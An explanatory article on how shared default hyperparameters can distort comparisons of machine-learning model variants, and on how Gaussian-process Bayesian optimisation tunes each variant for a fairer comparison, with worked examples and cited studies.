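# Default hyperparameters and Bayesian optimisation in comparisons of model variants

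## How a shared default setting can pick the wrong winner

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before a machine-learning model starts to train. The most familiar is the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each training step. Others include the depth of a neural network and the dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random. *High Per Parameter* (2022) contrasts these user-supplied values with ordinary parameters, such as the weights, which the training algorithm learns from the data. A model's score therefore depends on both its design and the hyperparameters it ran with.

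Machine learning researchers often compare variants, such as different neural architectures, loss functions, fine-tuning methods, input representations or training datasets. They train each variant, score it and report the winner. Running every variant under the same default setting takes the least compute. A default setting is a set of hyperparameter values taken from a software library, a benchmark or an earlier paper, without tuning for the variant at hand. In such a shared-default comparison, a variant may win because the settings happen to suit it. In a tuned comparison, the researcher first searches for good values for each variant separately, for instance with an automated method such as Bayesian optimisation. A ranking reversal occurs when the variant that wins under one protocol loses under the other.

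### Defaults, data splits and cross-validation

Library defaults are compromises. *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) describes them as values that should work well across many datasets, and says that software packages supply them "in an often ad hoc or heuristic manner". Defaults for a neural network are typically a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0. *Default Hyperparameter Configuration* (mlr-org, 2023), a guide to the library mlr3, recommends running the default as a baseline but warns that it usually does not give the best predictions.

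Comparing settings fairly requires data that the model has not trained on. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to choose hyperparameter settings, and a test set to measure the final score. An image-classification experiment might use 13,000 images for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Researchers keep the test set out of the search because a setting chosen for its score on some data tends to score better on those data than on new data, an excess known as selection bias. For this reason, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls it unfair to compare a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data.

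With little data, a single small validation set gives an unreliable score. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into k parts, holds out each part in turn for validation, trains on the rest, and averages the k scores. With 1,000 records and k = 5, the researcher trains five times, each time on 800 records, and scores each trained model on the other 200.

### The tunability identity

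Let f_A(λ) be the score of variant A at hyperparameter setting λ, with higher scores better, and let f_A* be the best score A can reach at any setting within the search space (the hyperparameters that the search may change, and the range allowed for each). The tunability of A at the default setting λ0 is the rise from the default to the best:

t_A = f_A* − f_A(λ0)

Tunability cannot be negative if the default lies inside the search space. The term comes from Probst and his co-authors, who define it as a fall in expected error, which is equivalent but with the sign reversed.

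Rearranging gives f_A(λ0) = f_A* − t_A, and likewise f_B(λ0) = f_B* − t_B for a second variant B. Subtracting one from the other:

f_A(λ0) − f_B(λ0) = (f_A* − f_B*) − (t_A − t_B)

The left side is the gap between the two variants at the shared default. On the right, the first bracket is the gap between them at their best, and the second is the distortion that the default introduces. Suppose A is better at its best, so the first bracket is positive. B then wins at the default whenever t_A − t_B exceeds f_A* − f_B*, which means that tuning improves A more than it improves B, by a margin larger than A's real lead. The same holds with A and B swapped. If the variant that is better at its best also gains less from tuning, the default exaggerates its lead, but the right variant still wins.

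A bad default can leave the ranking of two variants unchanged. If a learning rate lowers both scores by ten points, the gap between them stays the same. The ranking can change only if the default lowers one score more than the other, and a small difference is enough when the variants are close, as they often are in papers that report improvements of a point or less.

Tunability differs a good deal between methods. Probst and colleagues estimated it for six standard algorithms on 38 classification datasets. They scored random configurations by 10-fold cross-validation and fitted a model to predict the scores of untried ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Moving from the package defaults to the best setting for each dataset raised AUC by an average of 0.056 for support vector machines and 0.010 for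 random forests. Each package has its own defaults rather than one shared setting, but the identity has the same form. A support vector machine that was on average 0.04 better than a random forest when both were tuned would be slightly worse at the defaults. Tunability also depends on the defaults chosen. When Probst and colleagues replaced the package defaults with better ones derived from their experiments, the tunability of elastic net, a penalised linear model, dropped from 0.069 to 0.024.

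### An invented example with two curves

The following numbers are made up. Two variants differ only in how accuracy responds to the learning rate, and x stands for the base-10 logarithm of that rate, so that x = −3 means 0.001. The curves are

f_A = 80 − 8(x + 3)²

f_B = 81 − 8(x + 4)²

The curves of score against learning rate have the same shape for both variants. Variant A peaks at 80 when the learning rate is 0.001, and variant B peaks at 81 when it is 0.0001.

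| Learning rate | x | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3 | 80 | 73 | +7 |
| about 0.0003 | −3.5 | 78 | 79 | −1 |
| 0.0001 | −4 | 72 | 81 | −9 |
| Tuned for each variant | −3 for A, −4 for B | 80 | 81 | −1 |

A researcher whose library sets the default learning rate to 0.001 would report that A wins by seven points. In the identity, t_A is 0 and t_B is 8, so the reported gap is −1 − (0 − 8) = +7. A researcher with a default of 0.0001 would correctly report that B wins, but by nine points instead of one. The shared default gives the true difference only near x = −3.5, where both variants fall two points short of their best. The curves cross at x = −3.4375, a learning rate of about 0.00037, and A appears to win at any default above that.

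Neither researcher could detect the problem from their own results. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would reproduce the seven-point lead, because the error comes from where the default sits on the two curves, which new seeds do not change.

A published comparison shows a similar but smaller effect. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) hand-tuned a training recipe for each of two image classifiers of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S, keeping the number of passes through the data and the batch size equal. They then trained both networks under both recipes. On the validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6% under ResNet-50's recipe, while ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4% under DeiT-S's recipe. With each network under its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points.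 Under ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S scores 0.8 points lower and trails by 0.3.

The reversal is narrow. When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so a difference of 0.3 between two runs is suggestive at best. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of images, DeiT-S scored higher under both recipes, though its lead was negligible (68.1% to 67.9%) under the recipe built for ResNet-50.

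### Why a default may favour one variant

Sometimes a shared default favours one variant by luck, because it was set before the comparison and happens to be closer to that variant's best value. The best values can differ more than one might expect, even between methods that look alike. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Fixing weight decay at 0.1 for both would look like equal treatment but favour AdamW.

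The same value can even help one variant and ruin another. Initial biases, the starting values of the constants added to each unit's input, are an example. Strongly negative biases can help units with a sigmoid (S-shaped) response, because they keep most of their outputs near zero. A rectifier unit outputs zero for any negative input, so the same biases can leave it permanently at zero, with no gradient to move it. For this reason, *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013), a study of how networks forget an old task while learning a new one, used different ranges of initial biases for the two kinds of unit.

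In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how much performance can drop when eight workloads (combinations of a model and a task, from speech recognition to translation) share one setting. They sampled 100 settings for each of four optimisers and, for each optimiser, looked for the setting with the smallest worst-case drop across the workloads. Even with that setting, some workload performed between 17% and 24% worse, depending on the optimiser, than with its own best setting. These are worst cases over eight quite different problems, and the drop will usually be smaller for two variants of one architecture.

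The error is also likely to favour older methods, because defaults usually come from the methods that were popular when someone wrote them down. A new architecture that runs under its predecessor's settings is using values that earlier researchers chose for the predecessor. Dahl and colleagues make a similar point about optimisers, arguing that it is unsurprising that Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, does well on architectures that their designers built while training with Adam.

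An inherited default can also put the older method at a disadvantage. Several papers proposing new optimisers took their AdamW baseline from GPT-3's published training recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, measured by the amount of training text needed to reach a given loss. Many of the new optimisers were claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times on models of 1.2 billion parameters.

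The other systematic cause is effort. An author spends months with the new method and perhaps an afternoon with the baselines. If A runs at its best and B runs at the default, the reported gap is

f_A* − f_B(λ0) = (f_A* − f_B*) + t_B

and since t_B is never negative, the error always favours A. Running everything under one setting does not necessarily cure this. If the author arrived at the setting while developing A, then t_A is close to zero from the start, and the comparison has the same bias with a fairer appearance.

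Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, tuned seven neural recommendation models on three datasets and also ran each with arbitrary hyperparameter values from the search ranges. On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. On a set of film ratings, for example, the weakest tuned model scored 0.100 on a measure of how well it ranked its top ten suggestions, while the best untuned model scored 0.071 and reached 0.300 after tuning. Any of the seven could therefore have looked like a new state of the art if it had been tuned and the others had not. Arbitrary values put a model at a greater disadvantage than most library defaults do, so gaps this large should not be assumed in ordinary comparisons. However, of the 21 recommendation papers from 2022 they inspected, only two documented the search ranges and final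 values for all models and datasets, and six gave no information on how the baselines were set.

Models may have been tuned well even when the tuning is poorly documented. Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* summarises a survey of authors at the two conferences. Most respondents with experiments said that they had optimised their baselines as well as their own models. However, fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and the survey did not establish whether respondents had put equal effort into both.

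### Tuning by hand

Almost half of the tuning in that survey was manual. Hand tuning was long the normal way to adapt a model to its task, but it can also bias a comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a practitioner may be more skilful at choosing hyperparameters for familiar methods, and may have a conflict of interest that leads to better choices for a preferred method. To avoid these biases, they drew 25 random settings for each of their eight combinations of training algorithm and activation function. They warned that automation could introduce bias too, because a sophisticated search algorithm might favour whichever method best fitted its assumptions.

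Seven years later, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of skill directly in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*. They gave 31 people two hours to tune the same small image classifier, SqueezeNet, with identical data, hardware and random seeds. A web page hid the dataset's name and the network's design so that nobody could use specific knowledge of either. Participants had to choose four hyperparameters, including the optimiser and the batch size, and could change eleven more from their defaults. The researchers then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings and scored each run on the test set.

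Final accuracy rose with months of deep-learning practice (rank correlation 0.60), and experienced participants also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Even among those with more than nine months' experience, results differed by as much as 5%. Most of the experienced participants started from the defaults and adjusted from there, whereas beginners tended to change the optional settings at once, mostly by guessing.

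The experiment had 31 participants, one network and one dataset, so the exact correlation deserves little weight. It also did not test favouritism, since no participant had their own method to promote. It does show that the same network can get quite different scores depending on who tunes it. Two variants may therefore score differently only because different people tuned them, or because one person tuned both but knows one better. Anand and colleagues asked authors to tune the baseline with the same effort as the proposed model.

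### The case for identical settings

Given all this, one might expect researchers to have abandoned shared defaults. They have not, and there are good arguments on their side.

The first reason to keep the settings fixed is experimental control. If only the variant changes, any difference in score comes from the variant. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, deliberately used this design to test many proposed changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They wanted to know whether a change helps regardless of the hyperparameters, because they thought a useful improvement should not need special conditions. They conceded that this may be "an overly idealistic constraint". Still, an improvement that needs no retuning is easier for practitioners to adopt.

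A fixed setting also leaves less room for discretion. In a tuned comparison, someone has to choose the search space, and that choice affects the outcome. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW in two search spaces, one inside the other, with 20 trials in each (a trial is one evaluation of one setting). An image classifier ended with an error of 22.0% from the narrow space and 23.6% from the broad one. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) says that search spaces are often incomplete. Someone who knows a method well may routinely shuffle the data or stop training early, but a newcomer's search may not include such choices.

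Tuning each variant separately also takes too much compute when the models are large. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Narang and colleagues' comparison with a baseline and nineteen more recent changes, all trained under one recipe with no tuning per method. One run at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerators. Training all twenty configurations once therefore takes about 320 machine-hours, and giving each one 25 trials, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for their much smaller networks, would take about 8,000.

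Finally, many users never tune. *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,000 code repositories attached to research papers and found that most of the available hyperparameters were left untouched. Such users will get the score at the default, and they may not lose much by it. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) found across 59 datasets that particular hyperparameters could stay at a sensible default without loss, and that the default sometimes beat a short search. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) reported from more than 50,000 runs that trying several optimisers at their defaults works about as well as tuning a single one.

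These arguments are sound for the question they address, but giving two variants the same hyperparameter value does not necessarily put them under the same conditions. A weight decay of 0.1, for example, is close to the best value for AdamW and far from the best value for Lion. The difference in score at λ0 is a real effect of swapping one variant for the other at that setting. It carries over to other settings only if both variants respond to the hyperparameters in the same way, which cannot be checked by comparing them at a single setting.

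### Two different questions

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how well a variant performs for a user who does no tuning with how well it can perform at its best. Testing variants at a shared default measures untuned performance only if users of each variant would actually run those values. If variant B ships with its own recommended learning rate, testing it at A's learning rate measures neither B's untuned performance nor its best.

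Dahl and colleagues built this separation into AlgoPerf, their benchmark for training algorithms. Entrants can either use a limited number of tuning trials or submit an algorithm that runs with no outside tuning, in which case any adjustment it makes counts towards its training time. Results from Zhao and colleagues show why the distinction matters. HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its internal signals, ranked second at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it failed to train under the shared recipe with all three random seeds. That rules out HybridNorm at the larger size for anyone who planned to use the recipe unchanged. The study did not tune HybridNorm, so we don't know whether it would train with a different recipe.

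Claims that one architecture or method is better usually concern the second question, which calls for a different standard of fairness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the algorithms need not share hyperparameters, but each should have a comparable chance to perform well. It says authors should report the search space for each algorithm, the number of validation trials and the metric used to choose the final values. Current work still falls short of this standard. In a review of models that learn from relational databases, *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) finds that, with few exceptions, the published baselines are not comparable, and lists comparisons of tuned with untuned methods among the causes.

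## How Gaussian-process Bayesian optimisation tunes each variant

Each variant needs its own hyperparameter search to have a comparable chance of performing well. Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values, and random search draws settings at random. Neither uses earlier scores to choose the next trial. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to those scores, predicts the score at untried settings, and uses the predictions to pick the next trial. The extra calculation is worthwhile because each trial requires training the variant, which may take hours.

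The method has a long history outside machine learning. In 1964 Kushner proposed choosing the trial with the highest probability of beating the best result so far, and in 1978 Mockus and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the largest expected improvement. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, adapted the second rule to hyperparameter tuning, with a Gaussian process as the predictive model.

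For one variant, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the search space.
2. Run a few initial trials, at random or evenly spaced settings.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
4. Find the setting with the highest expected improvement.
5. Train and score the variant at that setting, and add the result to the data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the tuning budget runs out, then keep the best setting.

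The researcher then starts again from step 1 for the next variant.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions, and here the unknown function gives a variant's score at each setting x. The model assumes that the scores at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Before any trials, every setting has the same predicted score m (the prior mean) and the same uncertainty s (the prior standard deviation).

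The kernel, or covariance function, describes how strongly the scores at two settings x and x′ go together. The squared-exponential kernel is

c(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far the information from one trial reaches. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate and ℓ = 1, the scores at two learning rates a factor of ten apart have a correlation of 0.61. At a factor of a hundred the correlation falls to 0.14.

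After n trials, the prediction at an untried setting x is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

μ(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ (C + νI)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − c(x)ᵀ (C + νI)⁻¹ c(x)

Here y is the list of n observed scores, and y − m subtracts the prior mean from each. C is the n × n table of covariances between the settings already tried, and c(x) is the column of covariances between x and each of those settings. ᵀ turns that column into a row, I is the identity matrix, and ν is the variance of the noise in a single score. The first formula moves the prediction away from m according to the scores of nearby trials. The second lowers the uncertainty near trials by an amount that depends on their settings but not their scores.

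### Expected improvement

Let y* be the best score so far. A new trial at x improves on it by f(x) − y* if the new score is higher, and by zero otherwise. The average of this quantity over the predicted distribution is the expected improvement:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − y*) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − y*) / σ(x)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The first term favours trying settings with a high predicted score, and the second favours trying those whose predicted score is uncertain.

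For variant B of the two-curve example, the search space for x runs from −6 to −2, and the initial trials at x = −5 and x = −3 both scored 73. We assume a prior mean of 65, a prior standard deviation of 10, a length scale of 1 and no noise.

At x = −4, the covariance with each trial is 100 × exp(−0.5) = 60.7. The two trials have a variance of 100 each and a covariance of 13.5 with each other. Since both scores lie 8 points above the prior mean, the formulas reduce to

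μ = 65 + 8 × (60.7 + 60.7) / (100 + 13.5) = 73.5

σ² = 100 − 2 × 60.7² / (100 + 13.5) = 35.2, so σ = 5.9

With μ − y* = 0.55 before rounding, z is 0.09, and the expected improvement is 0.55 × 0.537 + 5.93 × 0.397 = 2.65. The same calculation at other settings gives:

| x | Learning rate | Predicted score | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 69.4 ± 7.9 | 1.66 |
| −3 | 0.001 | 73 (already tried) | 0 |
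| −3.5 | about 0.0003 | 73.5 ± 4.2 | 1.95 |
| −4 | 0.0001 | 73.5 ± 5.9 | 2.65 |

The predicted scores at −3.5 and −4 are almost equal, but −4 is further from both trials, so its score is more uncertain and its expected improvement is higher. The score at x = −2 is more uncertain still, but the low prediction there reduces the expected improvement. The tuner tries −4, where B scores 81. Once the Gaussian process includes that result, the highest expected improvement anywhere in the space falls to about 0.13, at x near −3.8 and −4.2, so further trials can gain little.

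The tuning budget affects which variant wins even in this small example. Variant A scores 48 at x = −5 and 80 at x = −3, so its initial trials already include its peak. With two trials each, A would win by 80 to 73, just as it did at the shared default of 0.001, but a third trial reverses the result.

The example took the prior mean, standard deviation and length scale as given, but a real search has to estimate them from the scores. Snoek and colleagues count D + 3 such quantities for a search over D hyperparameters: a length scale for each hyperparameter, plus the overall variance, the noise and the mean. Early in a search there may be fewer trials than quantities to estimate, so they averaged the expected improvement over many plausible values of these quantities. On a standard two-dimensional test function, this worked better than using a single best estimate.

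They also argued that the squared-exponential kernel assumes unrealistically smooth functions, and proposed the Matérn 5/2 kernel instead:

c(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r)

Here r is the distance between the two settings, with the difference in each hyperparameter divided by that hyperparameter's length scale. If the fitted length scale is very long, the hyperparameter hardly affects the predicted score.

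### Cross-validated scores, their cost and their noise

With k-fold cross-validation, one trial trains the variant k times at the same setting λ, and the tuner receives the mean:

f(λ) = (1/k) × (M₁(λ) + … + M_k(λ))

where M_j(λ) is the score on the j-th held-out part. The number of training runs is trials × folds × variants. Four variants with 50 trials and five folds need 1,000 runs, while a shared-default comparison on a single split needs four. Eggensperger, Feurer and colleagues, in *Towards an Empirical Foundation for Assessing Bayesian Optimization of Hyperparameters*, list the cost for a simple classifier of handwritten digits: up to 5 minutes per trial with one split, and up to 25 minutes with five folds. SMAC, one of the three tuners they compared, saves time by scoring a setting one fold at a time and comparing two settings only on the folds that both have completed.

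The Gaussian process accounts for noise in the scores through the variance ν. Suppose the five fold scores of a trial have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the folds were independent, their mean would have a standard error of about 4.5/√5 = 2 points, so ν would be about 4. With ν = 4, the prediction in the worked step changes from exactly 73 to 72.7 ± 2.0 at x = −3, and becomes 73.3 ± 6.1 at x = −4. The curve no longer has to pass through every observed score, which stops one lucky trial from dominating the search.

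The spread between folds is only a rough guide to ν. The k training sets overlap, so the fold scores are not independent. If every setting runs on the same folds, a difficult fold also lowers all the scores and does not affect which setting scores best. Snoek and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating ν from the scores. But ν covers only the variation between trials, so it cannot correct for a setting that happens to suit these particular data. That correction requires nested cross-validation.

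Setting the noise term ν to zero can waste trials on settings already tested. In *Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameters Tuning in Neural Networks*, Onorato and Liuzzi retrained a small image classifier at four settings with five seeds each, and validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. Neighbouring settings among the five best in an earlier search had differed by at most 0.19 points, so one run per setting was not enough to rank them. In a separate test on artificial functions, setting ν to zero raised the share of trials that repeated an earlier setting from 2.6% to 5.0%.

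### Hyperparameters that are not plain numbers

The worked step searched over the logarithm of the learning rate because equal ratios matter more than equal differences. If a tuner drew learning rates evenly between 0.000001 and 0.01, 90% of them would be above 0.001, and it would rarely test the region where B does best. A log scale also lets one length scale describe the whole range. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical search space for a support vector machine, in which all three hyperparameters are on log scales and one of them, the penalty C, runs from 1 to 1,000.

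A common shortcut for integer hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, is to treat them as real numbers and round the proposed values, but this can repeat a setting the tuner has already tried. In one of Onorato and Liuzzi's searches, an average of 14.6 out of 50 training runs were repeats. Excluding settings already tried prevented these repeats without making the final result worse.

Categorical hyperparameters, such as the choice of activation function, have no natural distances between options for a kernel to use. One workaround gives each option its own coordinate, equal to 1 if the option is active and 0 otherwise. Other tuners replace the Gaussian process with a model that accepts categories directly. SMAC uses random forests, and the Tree Parzen Estimator (TPE) models the distributions of good and bad settings.

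A hyperparameter is conditional if it has an effect only when another takes certain values. Momentum, for example, matters only if the chosen optimiser uses it. Spearmint, the Gaussian-process tuner in the comparison by Eggensperger and colleagues, did not use this structure, while SMAC and TPE could represent it. SMAC still consistently failed on one image dataset, where good results depended on switching on a preprocessing step and setting its strength, a conditional hyperparameter, to about 0.7. Spearmint failed on a second dataset. If the structure is simple, the researcher can avoid this problem by running a separate search for each branch.

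### Parallel trials and unequal running times

The basic loop waits for each trial to finish, which leaves other machines idle when they could run trials in parallel. Starting several trials at the setting with the highest expected improvement would repeat the same experiment. Snoek and colleagues instead draw possible results for the unfinished trials from the Gaussian process, compute the expected improvement for each set of results, and average these values. The average is low near the unfinished trials, so the next trial goes elsewhere.

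"Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms" proposes maximising expected improvement per second, using a second Gaussian process to predict how long each trial will take. This makes sense when the budget is a number of hours. When it is a number of trials, favouring quick settings has no benefit and may keep the search away from larger networks.

### A fair tuning protocol

Tuning each variant separately does not make a comparison fair if one search gets closer to its optimum than the other. Let r_A be the shortfall that remains after tuning A, meaning the difference between f_A* and the score at the setting that the tuner found. The tuned gap is then

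(f_A* − f_B*) − (r_A − r_B)

This has the same form as the identity for shared defaults, with the remaining shortfall in place of tunability. In the two-curve example, r_A was 0 and r_B was 8 after two trials each. A fair protocol is designed to make both shortfalls small or, when that isn't possible, roughly equal.

Researchers usually give each variant an equal tuning budget, but they have to decide whether to equalise trials or compute. If variant B takes twice as long to train as variant A, an equal number of trials gives B twice the compute, and equal compute gives it half the trials. Equal trials also tend to favour a variant with fewer hyperparameters, because its search space is easier to cover. Neither rule is neutral, so researchers should state which they used and preferably report results at several budgets.

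Each variant's search space should contain good values for that variant, so the ranges may need to differ between variants. It should also suit the number of trials. In the AdamW comparison described earlier, Dahl and colleagues found that the narrow search space gave better validation results than the broad one on all eight workloads at 20 trials. The broad space contained the narrow one, so it could not have done worse with enough trials. But for learning rate and weight decay together, the narrow ranges cover only about a tenth of the broad ones on a log scale, so only about two of the 20 trials would be expected to fall within them.

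If the best setting lies at the edge of its search range, the range may have been too small. Onorato and Liuzzi checked for this by tuning their image classifier twice, first with layer widths up to 192 and then up to 384. The wider range raised average test accuracy by 0.4 to 0.75 points, depending on the tuner. The choice of tuner mattered less, making a difference of at most 0.35 points within each range.

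The default setting should be one of the trials. Including it takes little compute and ensures that the tuned setting scores at least as well as the default on the data used for tuning. Researchers can then also report how each variant performs with and without tuning.

The final score should come from new training runs. At the end of each search, Onorato and Liuzzi retrained the three best settings with five new seeds each, chose the one with the highest mean validation accuracy, and only then measured it on the test set. This reduces the advantage of a setting that scored well in the search because of a lucky seed.

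The variants also need the same tuning goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on an image classifier for two training lengths, 186,666 and 233,333 steps. The median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%, a difference they could hardly distinguish from the variation between seeds. A researcher who wanted the lowest possible error might well publish the longer run. Someone else could then claim a speed improvement for a new optimiser that reaches the same error in 20% fewer steps, even though AdamW could have done the same if it had been tuned to save time.

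### Why the protocol is part of the method

Dahl and colleagues conclude from results like these that the tuning protocol is part of the method being compared. They treat AdamW as a template, incomplete until a researcher sets the learning rate, weight decay and several other values, or fixes a procedure for choosing them. The same template gives different results under different procedures, so an experiment can compare only particular combinations of template and procedure. On this view, "AdamW with 20 trials in the narrow space" and "AdamW with 20 trials in the broad space" are different methods.

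Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that the result of a comparison can depend on which hyperparameters are tuned. They used grid search to repeat a well-known comparison of optimisers on an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) beat Adam. When they also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam's update rule that most people leave alone, the optimisers performed about equally well. Both results were statistically clear, but significance tests measure the variation between runs under one protocol, so they cannot detect that another reasonable protocol would lead to a different conclusion.

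Dahl and colleagues were writing about training algorithms, but their reasoning seems to apply to architectures and loss functions too, since training these also requires a learning rate. Each result belongs to one search space and one budget, but if B beats A in several reasonable search spaces and at several budgets, the general claim that B is better has good support. If the winner changes, readers should know. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that the choice between SGD and Adam depended on the learning rate. It accepts that a search space is itself a choice, but argues that choosing ranges is still more principled than choosing single points, partly because a declared range makes the researcher's assumptions visible.

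Dahl and colleagues place some of the responsibility on inventors, who could publish tuning instructions for a few typical budgets. They also point out that some tuning goes unrecorded. A researcher who tries a thousand methods on a few tasks and keeps the one that works "without much tuning" has in effect tuned it to those tasks. No search protocol can correct for that, so they suggest testing on a wider range of tasks, including new ones.

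### Do defaults help the search?

If a tuner starts near the defaults, a variant with good defaults might have a lasting advantage. In *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026) tested whether library defaults, mainly from scikit-learn, make better starting points than random settings. They tuned random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks on five datasets, using three tuning programs and 3-fold cross-validation. Some searches began at the default itself and continued for 15 trials, while others began with three to five points drawn from around the default and continued for 30.

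Neither approach was significantly better than a random start. Searches that began at the default reached their best score at least 10% sooner in 19 of 48 combinations and later in 12 (p = 0.141). They ended with a better score in 11 and a worse one in 17 (p = 0.908). Starting close to the defaults raised the early scores, but the advantage faded as the search continued.

The experiment could have missed a small effect, since one of its four tests had only 22 comparisons left after excluding ties and the datasets had at most 1,000 rows. It also included no large neural networks. Still, the result suggests that including the default among the trials does little to favour one variant, provided the search continues for some time afterwards. With a budget of only three or four trials, the early advantage could still decide the winner.

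Better starting points exist. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a set of 200 configurations, chosen in advance for their performance on synthetic datasets, scored higher on average than a random search over 4,000. The random search got slightly worse beyond 500 to 750 configurations because it began to overfit the validation data. If such a set exists for only one of the variants, using it would give that variant an advantage even if every variant had the same number of trials.

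### Does a fair comparison need a Bayesian method?

Random search can also tune each variant separately, with the same budget and equally careful search spaces. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred it for their comparison of training methods and expected 25 random trials to be enough on simple datasets. They warned that a more sophisticated tuner may favour some methods over others, which is reasonable in principle. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel is built on the assumption that nearby settings have similar scores. If variant A's scores vary smoothly and variant B's change abruptly, the tuner will predict A's scores more accurately and may leave B further below its best achievable score.

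Smoothness differs between models. Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *ExaTune*, used 5-fold cross-validation to score every point on eight large grids of settings, 285,080 points in total. They measured ruggedness by comparing the variation in scores among neighbouring settings with the variation over the whole grid, so that 0 is perfectly smooth. Ruggedness was 0.035 for a support vector machine classifying digits and 0.458 for a nearest-neighbour model classifying wines. It also depends on the data. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, it ranged from 0.065 to 0.272 across three datasets.

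The effect on the scores was small. On seven of the grids, Dick and Lonsway gave several tuners 100 trials each. The best setting from random search scored on average 0.0022 below the true optimum, and the best from Bayesian optimisation scored 0.0015 below. These averages combine different kinds of score and could hide a larger gap on one dataset. The grids also covered classical models with at most seven hyperparameters. Still, if both methods usually get this close, neither should bias the comparison much.

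Larger differences have occurred, particularly in older experiments. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned the same neural network on two image datasets. SMAC had the lower average validation error on one (19.0%, against 20.9% for Spearmint), and Spearmint had the lower error on the other (50.1%, against 52.7% for SMAC). Each average comes from five to eight completed runs whose scores varied a good deal, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but a gap of two points would be enough to reverse many published rankings.

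The best evidence that Bayesian methods search more efficiently comes from a 2020 competition organised by Turner and colleagues. Each entry tuned standard machine-learning models on 60 hidden problems, with 16 rounds of eight parallel trials. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and the organisers found Bayesian optimisation consistently effective. The competition measured only validation scores, so it shows that the better entries searched more efficiently, but not how much accuracy they gained on new data.

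Onorato and Liuzzi found that Bayesian optimisation outperformed random search in one experiment but not significantly in another. In the first, they ranked 15 methods on 20 benchmark tasks for tuning neural networks on tabular data. Random search came last with an average rank of 14.9, while the standard Gaussian-process methods averaged between 3.5 and 7.1. In the second, they tuned their image classifier with 50 training runs per search. All the tuners they tested finished within 0.35 points of each other in test accuracy, and no Bayesian variant was significantly better than random search. The best Bayesian variant beat Sobol search, a quasi-random method that spaces its trials evenly, in all ten paired runs, but its average gain of 0.29 points was smaller than the standard deviation between training seeds.

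These results are compatible. The image experiment varied only the layer widths and three learning rates, and Onorato and Liuzzi note that accuracy may hardly depend on them. When most settings are about equally good, any search method will find a good one. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) adds that random search works well even in large spaces if only a few hyperparameters have much effect, which is often the case. Bayesian optimisation helps more when several hyperparameters matter and each trial takes too much computation to run many of them.

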